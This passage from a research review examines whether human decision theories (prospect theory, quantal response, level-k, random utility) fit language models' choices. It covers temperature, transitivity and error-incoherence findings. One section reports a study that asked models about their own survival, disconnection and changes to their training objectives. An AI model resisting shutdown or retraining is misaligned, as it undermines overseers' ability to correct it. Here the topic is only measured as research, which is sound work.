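Some of this instability may be due to poor matches between phrases and numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" replaced 10 per cent, although the model had treated the phrase as 46 per cent. The matches were much closer for Qwen2.5-14B, but its coefficient still rose from 1.91 to as much as 2.85, well beyond the margin of error. However, prospect theory had fitted that model's original choices badly, so the 1.91 figure means little. The experiment shows that the fitted parameters are unstable, but not how much of the instability comes from the models.

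### A good fit with little loss aversion

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, got much better fits with a beta that could vary. They asked nine models to choose between a sure amount and an even gamble, with stakes of up to £12. Each model simulated 30 participants, who made 90 choices each. Prospect theory fitted best for eight of the nine models, with a pseudo-R² of up to 0.81. The two experiments had no models in common and measured pseudo-R² against different baselines, so the free beta is only one possible reason for the better fits.

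The models' loss-aversion coefficients ranged from 0.88 to 1.19, excluding Llama 4 Maverick, whose choices prospect theory did not fit. Its coefficient was 1.59. The classic estimate for people is 2.25, and a recent review of many experiments estimated 1.96.

Prospect theory fits well even though the models have almost no loss aversion, because most of the improvement over expected value came from diminishing sensitivity. Marks and Vollberg compared theories with a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. For Kimi K2.5, a theory based only on expected value scored 2,055. Adding diminishing sensitivity, by letting the value of money curve for both gains and losses, reduced this to 1,352, and adding loss aversion reduced it only to 1,292. Most models largely followed expected value but usually took the sure amount when the two options were equal on average. For gains, a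 curved value function can explain that preference without loss aversion.

The experiment used only 50:50 gambles, so it could not test whether the models distort small and large probabilities as people do. That distortion is an important part of prospect theory. Marks and Vollberg also scored each theory on the same choices they had used to fit it, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the theory would predict other choices well.

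The coefficient also varied with context. Kimi K2.5's was 1.07 when each choice came in a separate prompt, 1.18 when the prompt included its earlier answers, and 1.28 when all the choices came in one list. When the models instead rated how good or bad a single outcome would feel, eight of the nine rated gains more strongly than equal losses on the main measure, the reverse of loss aversion. In further tests on two models, this asymmetry shrank or disappeared in most cases when the models could compare outcomes.

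In a version about buying shares, the two models usually bought whenever the expected gain was positive and declined when it was zero. Any coefficient slightly above 1 predicts those choices, so the coefficient could not be estimated in those cases. Such a model is easy to predict in similar gambles, but its choices are weak evidence of how it would treat losses in a harder case.

An observer who assumed human loss aversion could badly misread models like these. Suppose a model accepts an even chance of winning £10 or losing £9. With a loss-aversion coefficient of 1 and a linear value function, the bet is worth 50p, so accepting it makes sense for an agent that wants money. An observer who assumed a coefficient of 2.25 would value the same bet at −£5.13 and would have to conclude that the model had made a large mistake or that it liked gambling for its own sake.

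### Stories that change the stakes

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested only whether models take more risks when they face losses, as prospect theory predicts for the kind of gambles it used, and did not estimate parameters. It presented the gambles as stories. In each story, five models chose between half a point for certain, a 50 per cent chance of 1 point and a 25 per cent chance of 2 points, which all have the same expected value. One version of each story described the points as gains and the other as losses avoided.

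Prospect theory's prediction held strongly in a story about a championship game. The models chose the certain option 89 per cent of the time when the team was level, and the riskiest option 86 per cent of the time when it was 15 points behind. In a naval crisis, they chose the middle option 75 per cent of the time when facing losses and 45 per cent when facing gains. Framing the choice as a gain or a loss made almost no difference in a story about a business merger, and it had the reverse effect in one about changing careers, where the models chose the certain option 87 per cent of the time to avoid a loss and 42 per cent of the time to achieve a gain.

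Payne concludes that models learned human habits of decision-making from language, and that different kinds of story evoke different habits. But the stories also change what a sensible agent would want. A coach who is 15 points behind with two minutes left gains nothing from losing by slightly less, so he has good reason to gamble even if he isn't loss averse, whereas a coach whose team is level can win with a small lead. Someone in a collapsing industry may also reasonably prefer a secure job. An observer needs to distinguish a human bias from a sensible response to different goals, since either could produce the same choices.

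Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the problem in mathematical symbols, without a story. They rated the options equally good in 99 per cent of runs, for both gains and losses. When he made them choose, they always took the certain option. He takes this as evidence that the framing effect comes from language. However, o3's reasoning treated value as linear in the amount, apparently because the problem defined it that way. A model that follows this definition should not show diminishing sensitivity or loss aversion. The result shows that both models can do the calculation, but a fairer test would have given them the amounts and probabilities without telling them how to value the outcomes.

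### Learning from wins and losses

In real decisions, agents often have to discover the odds. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied such decisions with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay more at first but lose money in the long run because of occasional penalties. The other two pay less but are better overall. Five models and 120 people played the game.

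All five models did better than people at the card game. When Li and colleagues fitted a learning model with a loss-aversion coefficient, four of the five had higher coefficients than people, and GPT-4o's was about the same. Marks and Vollberg found the opposite, but both results could be right. In the card game, avoiding the decks with heavy penalties also makes the most money, so fast learning and strong loss aversion can be hard to tell apart. The models in the card game also learned from outcomes, whereas Marks and Vollberg told theirs the odds. "Loss aversion" may therefore refer to different things in the two experiments.

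In another task, players saw ten red and blue boxes and bet on the colour of the one that hid a coin. People bet cautiously when the split was 6:4 and much more when it was 9:1. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90 per cent of their points at every split, which is close to the best strategy for maximising the average score. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet less than 30 per cent and scored worse than people. Li and colleagues' fitted parameters showed two models to be more risk averse than people and three to be less so. All five distorted probabilities more than people did.

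These models can clearly make good choices even when their fitted parameters differ from those of humans. It is less certain whether the fitted theories describe how the models choose. A player who always bets 90 per cent could be following a utility function or a fixed habit that happens to suit the game.

### Quantal response in games

Games are harder to model because a player's best choice depends on what others do. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses by a softmax, and each player's expectations about the others are correct:

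$$P_i(a) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\,U_i(a, P_{-i})\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\!\big(\beta\,U_i(a', P_{-i})\big)}$$

U is the player's average payoff from an action, given the other players' choice probabilities, P₋ᵢ. Each player's probabilities depend on everyone else's, so a modeller must solve for all of them together.

Suppose Ann and Bob each choose left or right. Ann wins 4 points if both choose left and 1 point if both choose right. Bob wins 1 point if they choose differently. If both play perfectly, Ann chooses left 50 per cent of the time and Bob chooses left 20 per cent of the time. Ann's larger prize affects only Bob's choices, because he could exploit any preference she showed for left. With a beta of 1, quantal response predicts that Ann chooses left 72 per cent of the time and Bob 39 per cent. Ann now favours left because of the larger prize, which seems closer to how an ordinary player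 would behave.

In 2025, Jingru Jia and colleagues fitted a related model to the choices of 22 language models in 13 games. Their version combines noisy choice with a limited number of steps of strategic reasoning. They used the fitted parameters to compare how deeply the language models reason. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did best in most of the games, and larger language models did not always do better.

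Pechon-Elkins and Chun audited this kind of measurement in 2026 and found serious problems, including parser faults that invalidated earlier results. A parser is the program that extracts a choice from a model's written answer. Marks and Vollberg also found a parser fault when they checked their own data. Their parser took the last number in each reply as the rating, but Grok 4.3 sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it. As a result, the parser recorded the wrong value in 25 of 2,400 cases, sometimes with the wrong sign. Marks and Vollberg could correct these errors because they had kept the original answers.

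The audit also found that the fitted beta, or lambda, depends on the units of the payoffs, as it does in any softmax. Someone who recorded payoffs in pence instead of pounds would get a beta 100 times smaller from the same choices, and could mistake this for a difference in rationality. Researchers can avoid this by dividing payoffs by the range between the best and worst outcomes, but they then have to assume that the size of the range doesn't affect how carefully the agent chooses.

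Decoding temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks each token, changes lambda as well. For a model that answers with a single token, the log odds between two answers are

$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \frac{z_a - z_b}{T}$$

where z is the network's score for each answer and T is the temperature. If one answer scores 1 more than the other, the model gives it 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent at 0.5. The network is the same, but its fitted beta has doubled. The effect is less predictable when the model reasons in writing first. Researchers can't always control the setting either. Marks and Vollberg asked for 0.5 throughout, but OpenAI's reasoning models accept only 1.0.

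Pechon-Elkins and Chun's strongest evidence against the game-theoretic models comes from a simple baseline that gives each language model its own fixed tendency to choose in a certain way. This baseline predicted choices held back from the fitting as well as or better than every equilibrium and quantal-response model they tested. If a fixed tendency predicts choices this well, a good quantal-response fit is weak evidence that a language model is weighing payoffs against its opponents' likely moves. A language model might look strategic in these games simply because its usual choice is often the right one.

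### Counting steps of reasoning

Level-k models make a more specific claim about how players think. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, and so on:

$$a^{(k)} = \mathrm{BR}\big(a^{(k-1)}\big)$$

An observer can infer a player's level from a choice only in a game where each level leads to a different choice. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, show that some games used to test language models don't meet this condition. Suppose two players each claim some of ten items and get nothing if their claims total more than ten. If a level-0 player claims six, a level-1 player's best reply is four, and a level-2 player's best reply to four is six, so levels 0 and 2 make the same claim.

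Zhang and Sarkar therefore designed or adapted four games that distinguish the levels. In one, five players sit in a ring and choose numbers from 1 to 20. Each player earns their chosen number in points, plus 10 points if it is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's number and 3 points if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. Starting from 20, the successive best replies are 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Because the sequence jumps up twice, a model can't find the right answer by subtracting 3 each time.

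Four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, stayed accurate up to ten steps of reasoning when the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, whereas people seldom get beyond about four. The models' mistakes came from taking the wrong number of steps, and they rarely miscalculated a reply. When they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves, they did much worse, and their accuracy varied a good deal between games.

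These results show that language models can follow the level-k procedure, but not that they use it when nobody describes an opponent's reasoning to them. The human limit on the number of reasoning steps doesn't apply to them in this setting. Their difficulty was judging what kind of player they faced, which a standard level-k model doesn't cover because it assumes a belief about the opponent.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without such a description, in the game of guessing two thirds of the average. People's guesses average about 37 and are spread over several levels of reasoning, but each Qwen model mostly guessed one or two numbers. Raising the temperature widened the spread around a model's usual guess but did not produce the human mixture of levels.

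The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature. The level assigned to this guess depends on the assumed starting point. If level 0 guesses 50, as Teo assumes, the next two levels are 33.3 and 22.2, so 44.44 matches no level. If level 0 guesses the maximum of 100, 44.44 is level 2. An observer who could choose the starting point after seeing the guess could assign the model almost any level.

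Teo also had the models play a ten-round game in groups of four. In each round, a player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put in a shared pot, which returned 0.4 tokens to every player for each token contributed. A selfish player does best by contributing nothing. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then contribute less. In the data Teo used, their contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round. Models of every size increased their contributions slightly on average. The largest model almost always kept contributing, even when the prompt identified the last round.

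Teo concludes that a model retrieves a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and then keeps using it, which resembles the fixed propensity in the audit. However, the evidence comes from a single-author working draft about one older family of fairly small models. Teo also cites a study of 25 models in which more capable ones stopped cooperating in the last round. And Zhang and Sarkar's models could hardly have retrieved the answers to a new game with an irregular sequence of best replies.

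### Predicting choices in a new framing

Most of these studies fit a theory to a set of choices and judge it on the same set. It would be much better to fit each theory to a model's choices in one framing, fix the theory's parameters, and use it to predict the same model's choices in other framings. For example, researchers could fit prospect theory to numerical gambles and test it on the same amounts and probabilities written in words, presented as a decision about shares, and set in a story about careers. They could do the same for quantal response and level-k, using games with identical payoffs but different stories. To avoid the problem with Payne's football coach, each prompt would have to state the goal and make clear that only the points count.

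The theories would need to be compared with baselines that make no psychological assumptions. One should predict that the language model chooses the safer or more cooperative option as often as it did before. Another should follow expected value, with beta as a free parameter, and a third could be a flexible statistical model trained on the amounts, probabilities and past choices. All the comparisons would use the same decoding temperature and payoff scale, and researchers would keep the original answers so that others could check how they were parsed.

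Each theory's score would be the average log probability it assigned to the new choices. Suppose a language model takes the safer option 80 per cent of the time in every framing. The simple propensity, which predicts 80 per cent throughout, scores −0.50. A theory that predicts 90 per cent in half the choices and 50 per cent in the other half scores −0.62, even if it fitted the original choices better.

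If prospect theory beat these rivals with its parameters fixed, an observer would have good reason to use it for that language model, even if the model's loss-aversion coefficient was 1. If it won only after researchers refitted it to each framing, its equations might be right, but an observer would not know which parameters to use when the model's goal was unknown. Researchers should also give people the same choices, because people's parameters may shift between framings too, and models should not have to be more stable than people.

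## Whether repeated sampling varies the way human choices do

A language model may choose differently when asked the same question again. People do this too, and random utility models explain it by shifts in their values or rankings. If language models vary for similar reasons, the variation can be used, as it is with people, to estimate how strongly a model prefers one option to another. If they don't, the same calculation may reflect the software that runs the model more than the model's goals.

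### Where a model's variation comes from

For each token it writes, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. At a decoding temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token.

Output can still vary at a temperature of zero, because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A company's servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions.

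In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. Since each token becomes part of the input for the next, a small early difference can change the rest of a long answer. When the researchers made the model's calculations add numbers in the same order every time, all 1,000 responses were identical.

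An agent that operates a computer also has to deal with changes in its environment, such as a page that loads late. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes by running the same desktop tasks repeatedly. One agent based on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78 per cent of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36 per cent.

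They ran three smaller models at temperature zero with the order of additions fixed, and in a further test also made each model reuse one plan. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which all three runs succeeded:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Temperature zero | Temperature zero and a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2 | 16.6 | 21.9 |
| OpenCUA | 12.5 | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2 | 20.5 | 16.9 |

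Setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness helped two models and hurt the third, but made none fully reliable. Each still succeeded more often in a single run than in all three, so some of the remaining variation must have come from outside the sampling program. Cosmetic changes to the desktop also affected some models, and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's three-run success rate from 61.2 to 55.7 per cent.

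Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to state what the automatic checker would look for, GPT-5's three-run success rate rose from 45.4 to 57.6 per cent, Claude's from 61.2 to 67.3 and Kimi 2.5's from 35.7 to 38.2. Two rounds of refining the agent's plans then raised GPT-5's rate to 65.1 per cent and Kimi's to 42.4, but did not help Claude.

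Ambiguous instructions are a special problem for goal inference. Suppose someone tells an agent to put some files in order, and it sorts them by date in one run and by name in another. An observer who treats all variation as noise will count one of these as a mistake, although the agent may have interpreted the request differently, and reasonably, each time.

### Why people change their choices

Human choices vary partly because the same sight or sound produces a slightly different signal in the nervous system each time. People also remember different things on different occasions, lose concentration and press the wrong button, or want something else when they are hungry. Practice between trials can also change their choices.

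In a 1994 study, John Hey and Chris Orme gave 80 people the same 100 pairs of gambles twice, some days apart. About a quarter of the choices changed. If all the pairs were equally hard and the two answers were independent, people would have picked their usual favourite about 85 per cent of the time, since 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 is roughly 0.25.

A language model that picks one gamble 85 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 will reverse its choice about a quarter of the time when given the same choice again. At a temperature of 0.5 it will do so only about 6 per cent of the time, and at zero never, apart from rounding effects. Its reversal rate therefore depends partly on a setting that the developer chooses. A model that starts afresh with each prompt also doesn't get hungry or benefit from practice, although within a conversation a model's earlier answers can affect later ones.

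In models of human perception, noise enters before the decision. A person receives evidence equal to the true difference between two stimuli plus an error, and chooses according to the sign of that evidence. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, wanted to test this account on models that read images, but identical images produce identical scores for the possible answers. They therefore made many images with the same difference in contrast, size or shape, and varied irrelevant details such as the positions of objects.

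The gap between a model's scores for the two answers then behaved much like noisy evidence. Among images of equal difficulty, answers with a larger gap were more likely to be right. As the images became easier, the gap grew for right answers and generally shrank for wrong ones. The model of human choice predicts this, because an error on an easy image occurs only when noise pushes the evidence just past the boundary. Four models showed the pattern on nearly every perceptual task, though the gap for wrong answers did not shrink in a harder test with blurred scenes.

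This supports using a model of human perceptual noise across different images, but not across repeated runs on the same image. A person who looks again gets a new signal, and averaging several looks can improve their judgement, whereas a network computes the same scores each time, so extra samples only give a more precise estimate of those scores. Averaging out the network's errors requires changing the image.

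### Tokens and actions

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that softmax sampling of tokens is exactly a random utility model. The model acts as if it gave each token i a total score of

$$U_i = u_i + \tau\,\varepsilon_i$$

and picked the highest. Here u_i is the network's own score for the token, τ is the temperature and ε_i is random noise with a Gumbel distribution. Replacing u_i with the value of an action and τ with 1/β gives Boltzmann rationality. The formulas look the same, but a token's score can depend on its position or wording as well as on the value of the action it stands for.

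Buchanan and Foster tested this by asking 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, labelled A and B. Some pairs were identical, so a model with no bias toward a label would choose each label half the time. They scored an even split as 1 and always choosing the same label as 0. Average scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.836.

Even a score of 0.836 corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 would change the split to about 97 to 3. An observer who mistook low temperature for high rationality would then infer a strong preference between two identical portfolios. The bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, as Buchanan and Foster point out, but it can decide a choice between portfolios of nearly equal value.

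When averaged over both orders of presentation to remove this bias, the scores followed value closely. A simple formula that rewards expected return and penalises risk explained 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in score gaps among the seven models whose scores could be read directly. Boltzmann rationality can therefore describe one-token choices well in a narrow setting, but temperature alone does not determine beta. At a temperature of 1, if one portfolio is worth 1 unit more by the fitted formula, Gemma 4 31B picks it about 81 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 51 per cent.

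Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the original two also changed the odds between them. The change was equivalent to about 17 per cent for the most stable model and a factor of about 15 for the least stable. A softmax satisfies Luce's axiom if the scores stay fixed, but adding an option changes the prompt, so the network recalculates every option's score.

The difference between tokens and actions matters more when an agent can express the same action in several ways. Suppose a model can begin action X with one word, which has a probability of 0.4, and action Y with any of three words, each with a probability of 0.2. At a temperature of 1, it chooses Y 60 per cent of the time. Doubling beta in a Boltzmann model over the two actions would raise this to 69 per cent. But halving the decoding temperature squares the token probabilities before rescaling them, so Y falls to 43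 per cent, and at a temperature of zero the model always chooses X.

Lowering the temperature guarantees more consistent answers, but not better judgement. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time on one question and 40 per cent on another, with two possible answers to each. At temperature zero, it is always right on the first question and always wrong on the second, so its average accuracy is still 50 per cent. When people take more time over a choice, by contrast, their answers can become both more consistent and more accurate.

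### One ranking or several

Researchers can test random utility models by asking an agent to compare many pairs of options. Suppose it chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time. If its choices come from one fixed score per option, plus independent noise of the same kind for every option, it must choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The score gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so the agent should choose A over C at least as reliably as it chooses the higher-scoring option in either of the other pairs. Decision theorists call this condition strong stochastic transitivity.

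Other models of choice require more or less than this. The table shows how often the agent must choose A over C under each:

| Model | A over B 70%, B over C 80% | A over B 60%, B over C 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice | Exactly 90% | Exactly 69% |
| Any independent, identical noise around one score per option | At least 80% | At least 60% |
| One ranking, followed at least half the time in each pair | At least 50% | At least 50% |
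| A mixture of rankings | At least 50% | At least 20% |

An agent with a mixture of rankings has several consistent rankings and uses one of them on each occasion, so its choices can look irrational overall. For example, an agent that is equally likely to rank three options ABC, BCA or CAB will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and will choose B over C and C over A just as often. A Boltzmann observer would find that equal values fit these choices best and conclude that the agent is indifferent between the options, although it has a strict ranking on every occasion.

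Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on four sets of 50 items. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, or which of two people a runaway car should hit. The models compared every pair several times, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

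Chawla and colleagues tested how many violations of strong stochastic transitivity noise alone could produce. They scored each item by its average rate of being chosen, fitted a curve in which the chance of choosing one item over another depended only on the gap between their scores, and simulated 1,000 data sets from it. The models' violations were larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases, even with the prompt and order held fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

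The violations differed greatly in size. With the prompt and order fixed, the average excess over the simulations was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. A single noisy ranking could still approximate the Qwen model very well on that task.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+\exp(\theta_{jk}-\theta_{ik})}\right]$$

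Here π_k is how often the model uses ranking k, θ_ik is item i's score in that ranking, and α_k is the chance of ignoring the scores and choosing at random, like a human lapse. The formula was fitted to four fifths of the pairs and tested on the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest on half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent on jokes and city populations.

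Chawla and colleagues use "random utility" only for models that add independent noise to a single score for each item. Economists' broader definition also includes mixtures of rankings, which economists and psychologists developed to explain people's choices. The results therefore count against the independent-noise model of human choice, which includes Boltzmann rationality, and in favour of the mixture model.

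However, several rankings don't necessarily mean several goals. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, actually the 19th largest city, third in two rankings that together accounted for 41 per cent of its choices, and 41st in its most common ranking. These look like conflicting beliefs about Denver's population, so an observer who treated each ranking as a set of preferences would misread them.

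The mixture also does not explain some of the violations. Gemma 4 31B violated strong stochastic transitivity on the car dilemmas, but the mixture had only one ranking for it there. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise affecting related items together could produce similar results to several rankings.

### What pooling can hide

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found much less support for mixtures. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical safety. Each model saw six sets of examples in two presentation orders, which gave 60 complete sets of comparisons. They read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the models instead of estimating them from repeated samples.

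In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking agreed with the model's more probable answer to every comparison. Each of those answers had a probability of at least 90 per cent in only 8 sets. A mixture of rankings fitted 13 sets. The fit depended partly on the order of presentation. Reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, it moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad in Grok's ranking.

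When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. For three of these, the ranking from the averaged data matched none of the separate sets. Averaging can create such a fit because conflicting preferences partly cancel, which moves the probabilities closer to 50 per cent. A mixture always fits when the probability for every pair is exactly 50 per cent.

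This may explain part of the disagreement with Chawla and colleagues, whose main analysis pooled answers across prompts and orders. The violations of a single ranking that they found remained when both were fixed, but some of the extra rankings might still reflect wording or order. The two studies also used different standards, since Wasson and colleagues counted even a tiny violation as a failure, while Chawla and colleagues asked which formula predicted better. A mixture of rankings could approximate the choices better than one ranking without being exactly right.

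An earlier study, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), collected 60,000 choices from ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, using gambles that psychologists had designed to test transitivity in people. One pair offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 or an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75. A mixture of rankings usually described the models' choices best. In 600 tests, the study found substantial evidence against a single ranking once and against a mixture 10 times, and seven of these 11 cases came from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

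The result is weaker than it looks, because Song and colleagues combined answers from both presentation orders. A model that always chose the first gamble would appear to choose every gamble half the time, and would fit a mixture perfectly without comparing the gambles. Buchanan and Foster also averaged over both orders, but they have better evidence of a real ranking. Their models ranked three portfolios consistently in 86 to 100 per cent of cases, and the models' score gaps closely followed risk and return, which a position bias could not produce.

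### Models that vary less than people

A language model's choices may vary less than people's. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared people with GPT-4o and two versions of Claude as sellers in 60 rounds of an auction. In each round, sellers set the lowest price they would accept. The researchers created 40 sellers from each model and gave them the ages, sexes and academic fields of real participants.

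People's prices varied more than the models', with a standard deviation of 23.3 compared with 7.6 to 11.7. By an entropy measure, people's prices were as varied as a set of about 34 equally common prices, while GPT-4o's were as varied as a set of fewer than three. Repeating the experiment gave almost the same sequences of prices, with correlations above 0.99, and the results were consistent at temperatures from 0 to 1. The models likely assigned most of the probability to a few answers, which would explain why temperature had little effect.

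The models' steadier choices earned them only slightly more than people, an average of 33.0 to 34.5 points per round compared with 32.8. Anyone who took their consistency as a sign of skill would overrate them. The standard deviations combine differences between sellers with each seller's changes from round to round, so unlike Hey and Orme's experiment, they don't show how often one person would reverse the same choice. Showing the models some of the human data made their choices more varied, but still less varied than people's.

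### Asking copies of the same run

To test whether a mixture of rankings describes a language model, researchers would need to know whether the model keeps one ranking throughout a run. When a model answers in a single token, nothing random happens before the answer, so it can't have first drawn a ranking at random. Several rankings may still summarise its answers to different questions, and Chawla and colleagues claim only that models choose as if they had several rankings. A model that reasons in writing, however, could settle on a ranking in the text it samples before answering.

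To test whether a model settles on one ranking while reasoning or draws a new one for each comparison, researchers could let it reason about a set of options, save the text and have separate copies continue from it. Each copy would make a different comparison, so no copy's answer could influence another's. Suppose the model is equally likely to rank three options ABC, BCA or CAB. If it settles on one ranking while reasoning, the copies from one run should never produce a cycle. If it draws a new ranking for each comparison, about a third of runs should produce one. Psychologists can't copy a person halfway through a decision, so they have to infer this from repeated choices.

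To compare human and model variability, researchers should have people and language models make the same choices several times. They could then include single rankings, mixtures of rankings, and models with lapses in the test across framings proposed earlier, and analyse each person and each prompt separately. If the same few rankings kept predicting a language model's choices in new wordings and orders, researchers could reasonably use the mixture model from research on people, but if each wording needed new rankings, those rankings would not predict the language model's choices under other wordings.

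## How much of a model's error is systematic

Suppose a network picks the wrong one of two options in 40 per cent of its choices. If it is right 60 per cent of the time on every task, an observer can run each task 101 times and take the more common choice, which will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If it gets the same 40 per cent of tasks wrong in every run, extra runs don't help, and the observer may think the network is pursuing a goal when it is making mistakes, as with the agent that turned left at every junction.

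### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Statisticians separate random errors from repeated ones by comparing a model's answers with their own average. Bias is the gap between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around the average. For squared error,

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this split to ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal. Statisticians usually retrain a model many times and compare the results. Hägele and colleagues instead run one trained model many times on the same questions, and they call the variance's share of the total error-incoherence:

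$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$$

The sums are over the questions. A model scores 0 if it makes exactly the same errors in every run, and 1 if its errors are all random variation between runs.

A better model can have a higher error-incoherence. If one model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, its error-incoherence is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. If another has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06, its error-incoherence is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75. The second model has a fifth as much total error, with less bias and less variance, but its error-incoherence is three times as high.

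On a single question with a right or wrong answer, the share of a model's error that comes from variance equals the probability that the model is right. If that probability is p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to the error rate, 1 − p. Dividing the variance by the error rate leaves p. The share is therefore 0.9 for a model that is right 90 per cent of the time and 0 for one that is always wrong.

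### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), as well as SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs software and unit tests check the result. The researchers also asked the models about topics such as their own survival and changes to their training objectives.

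They generally collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and sampled three answers with each set. They also asked the commercial models for a probability for each option, so that the answers could reflect uncertainty instead of a guess. Their main measure for these tests uses the logarithms of the probabilities, but squared error gave similar results.

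Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for all the models and tasks when questions were grouped by how long a model reasoned on average. In SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. Open-ended questions about safety have no official answer, so only the variation among answers was measured, and it also grew with length. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

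Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning goes with more incoherence. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half was more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same. Asking a model to reason longer, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

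Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group of MMLU questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Wrong official answers could explain part of the increase in consistency on easy questions, because Hägele and colleagues assume that every official answer is right. If an official answer is wrong, a strong model that always gives the true answer will count as systematically mistaken, and such cases make up more of the measured error as models make fewer real mistakes.

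Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface was a valley that curved about 50 times as steeply in one direction as in another. Each network learned to predict the optimiser's next step from its current position, and then had to continue from its own predictions. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps, though it levelled off in the smaller networks when they lost the path and got stuck. Larger networks got closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. But the networks saw only steps toward the right objective, so they had little opportunity to learn a wrong one.

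Averaging several runs reduced variance without affecting bias. Using 320 answers per question from o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. In the example above, averaging six runs would reduce the second model's error from 0.08 to 0.03, but the first model's only from 0.40 to about 0.32. An agent that acts in the world usually can't average its runs, because it can't undo its actions, but an observer can rerun it in a sandbox and average the results.

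### What the authors conclude

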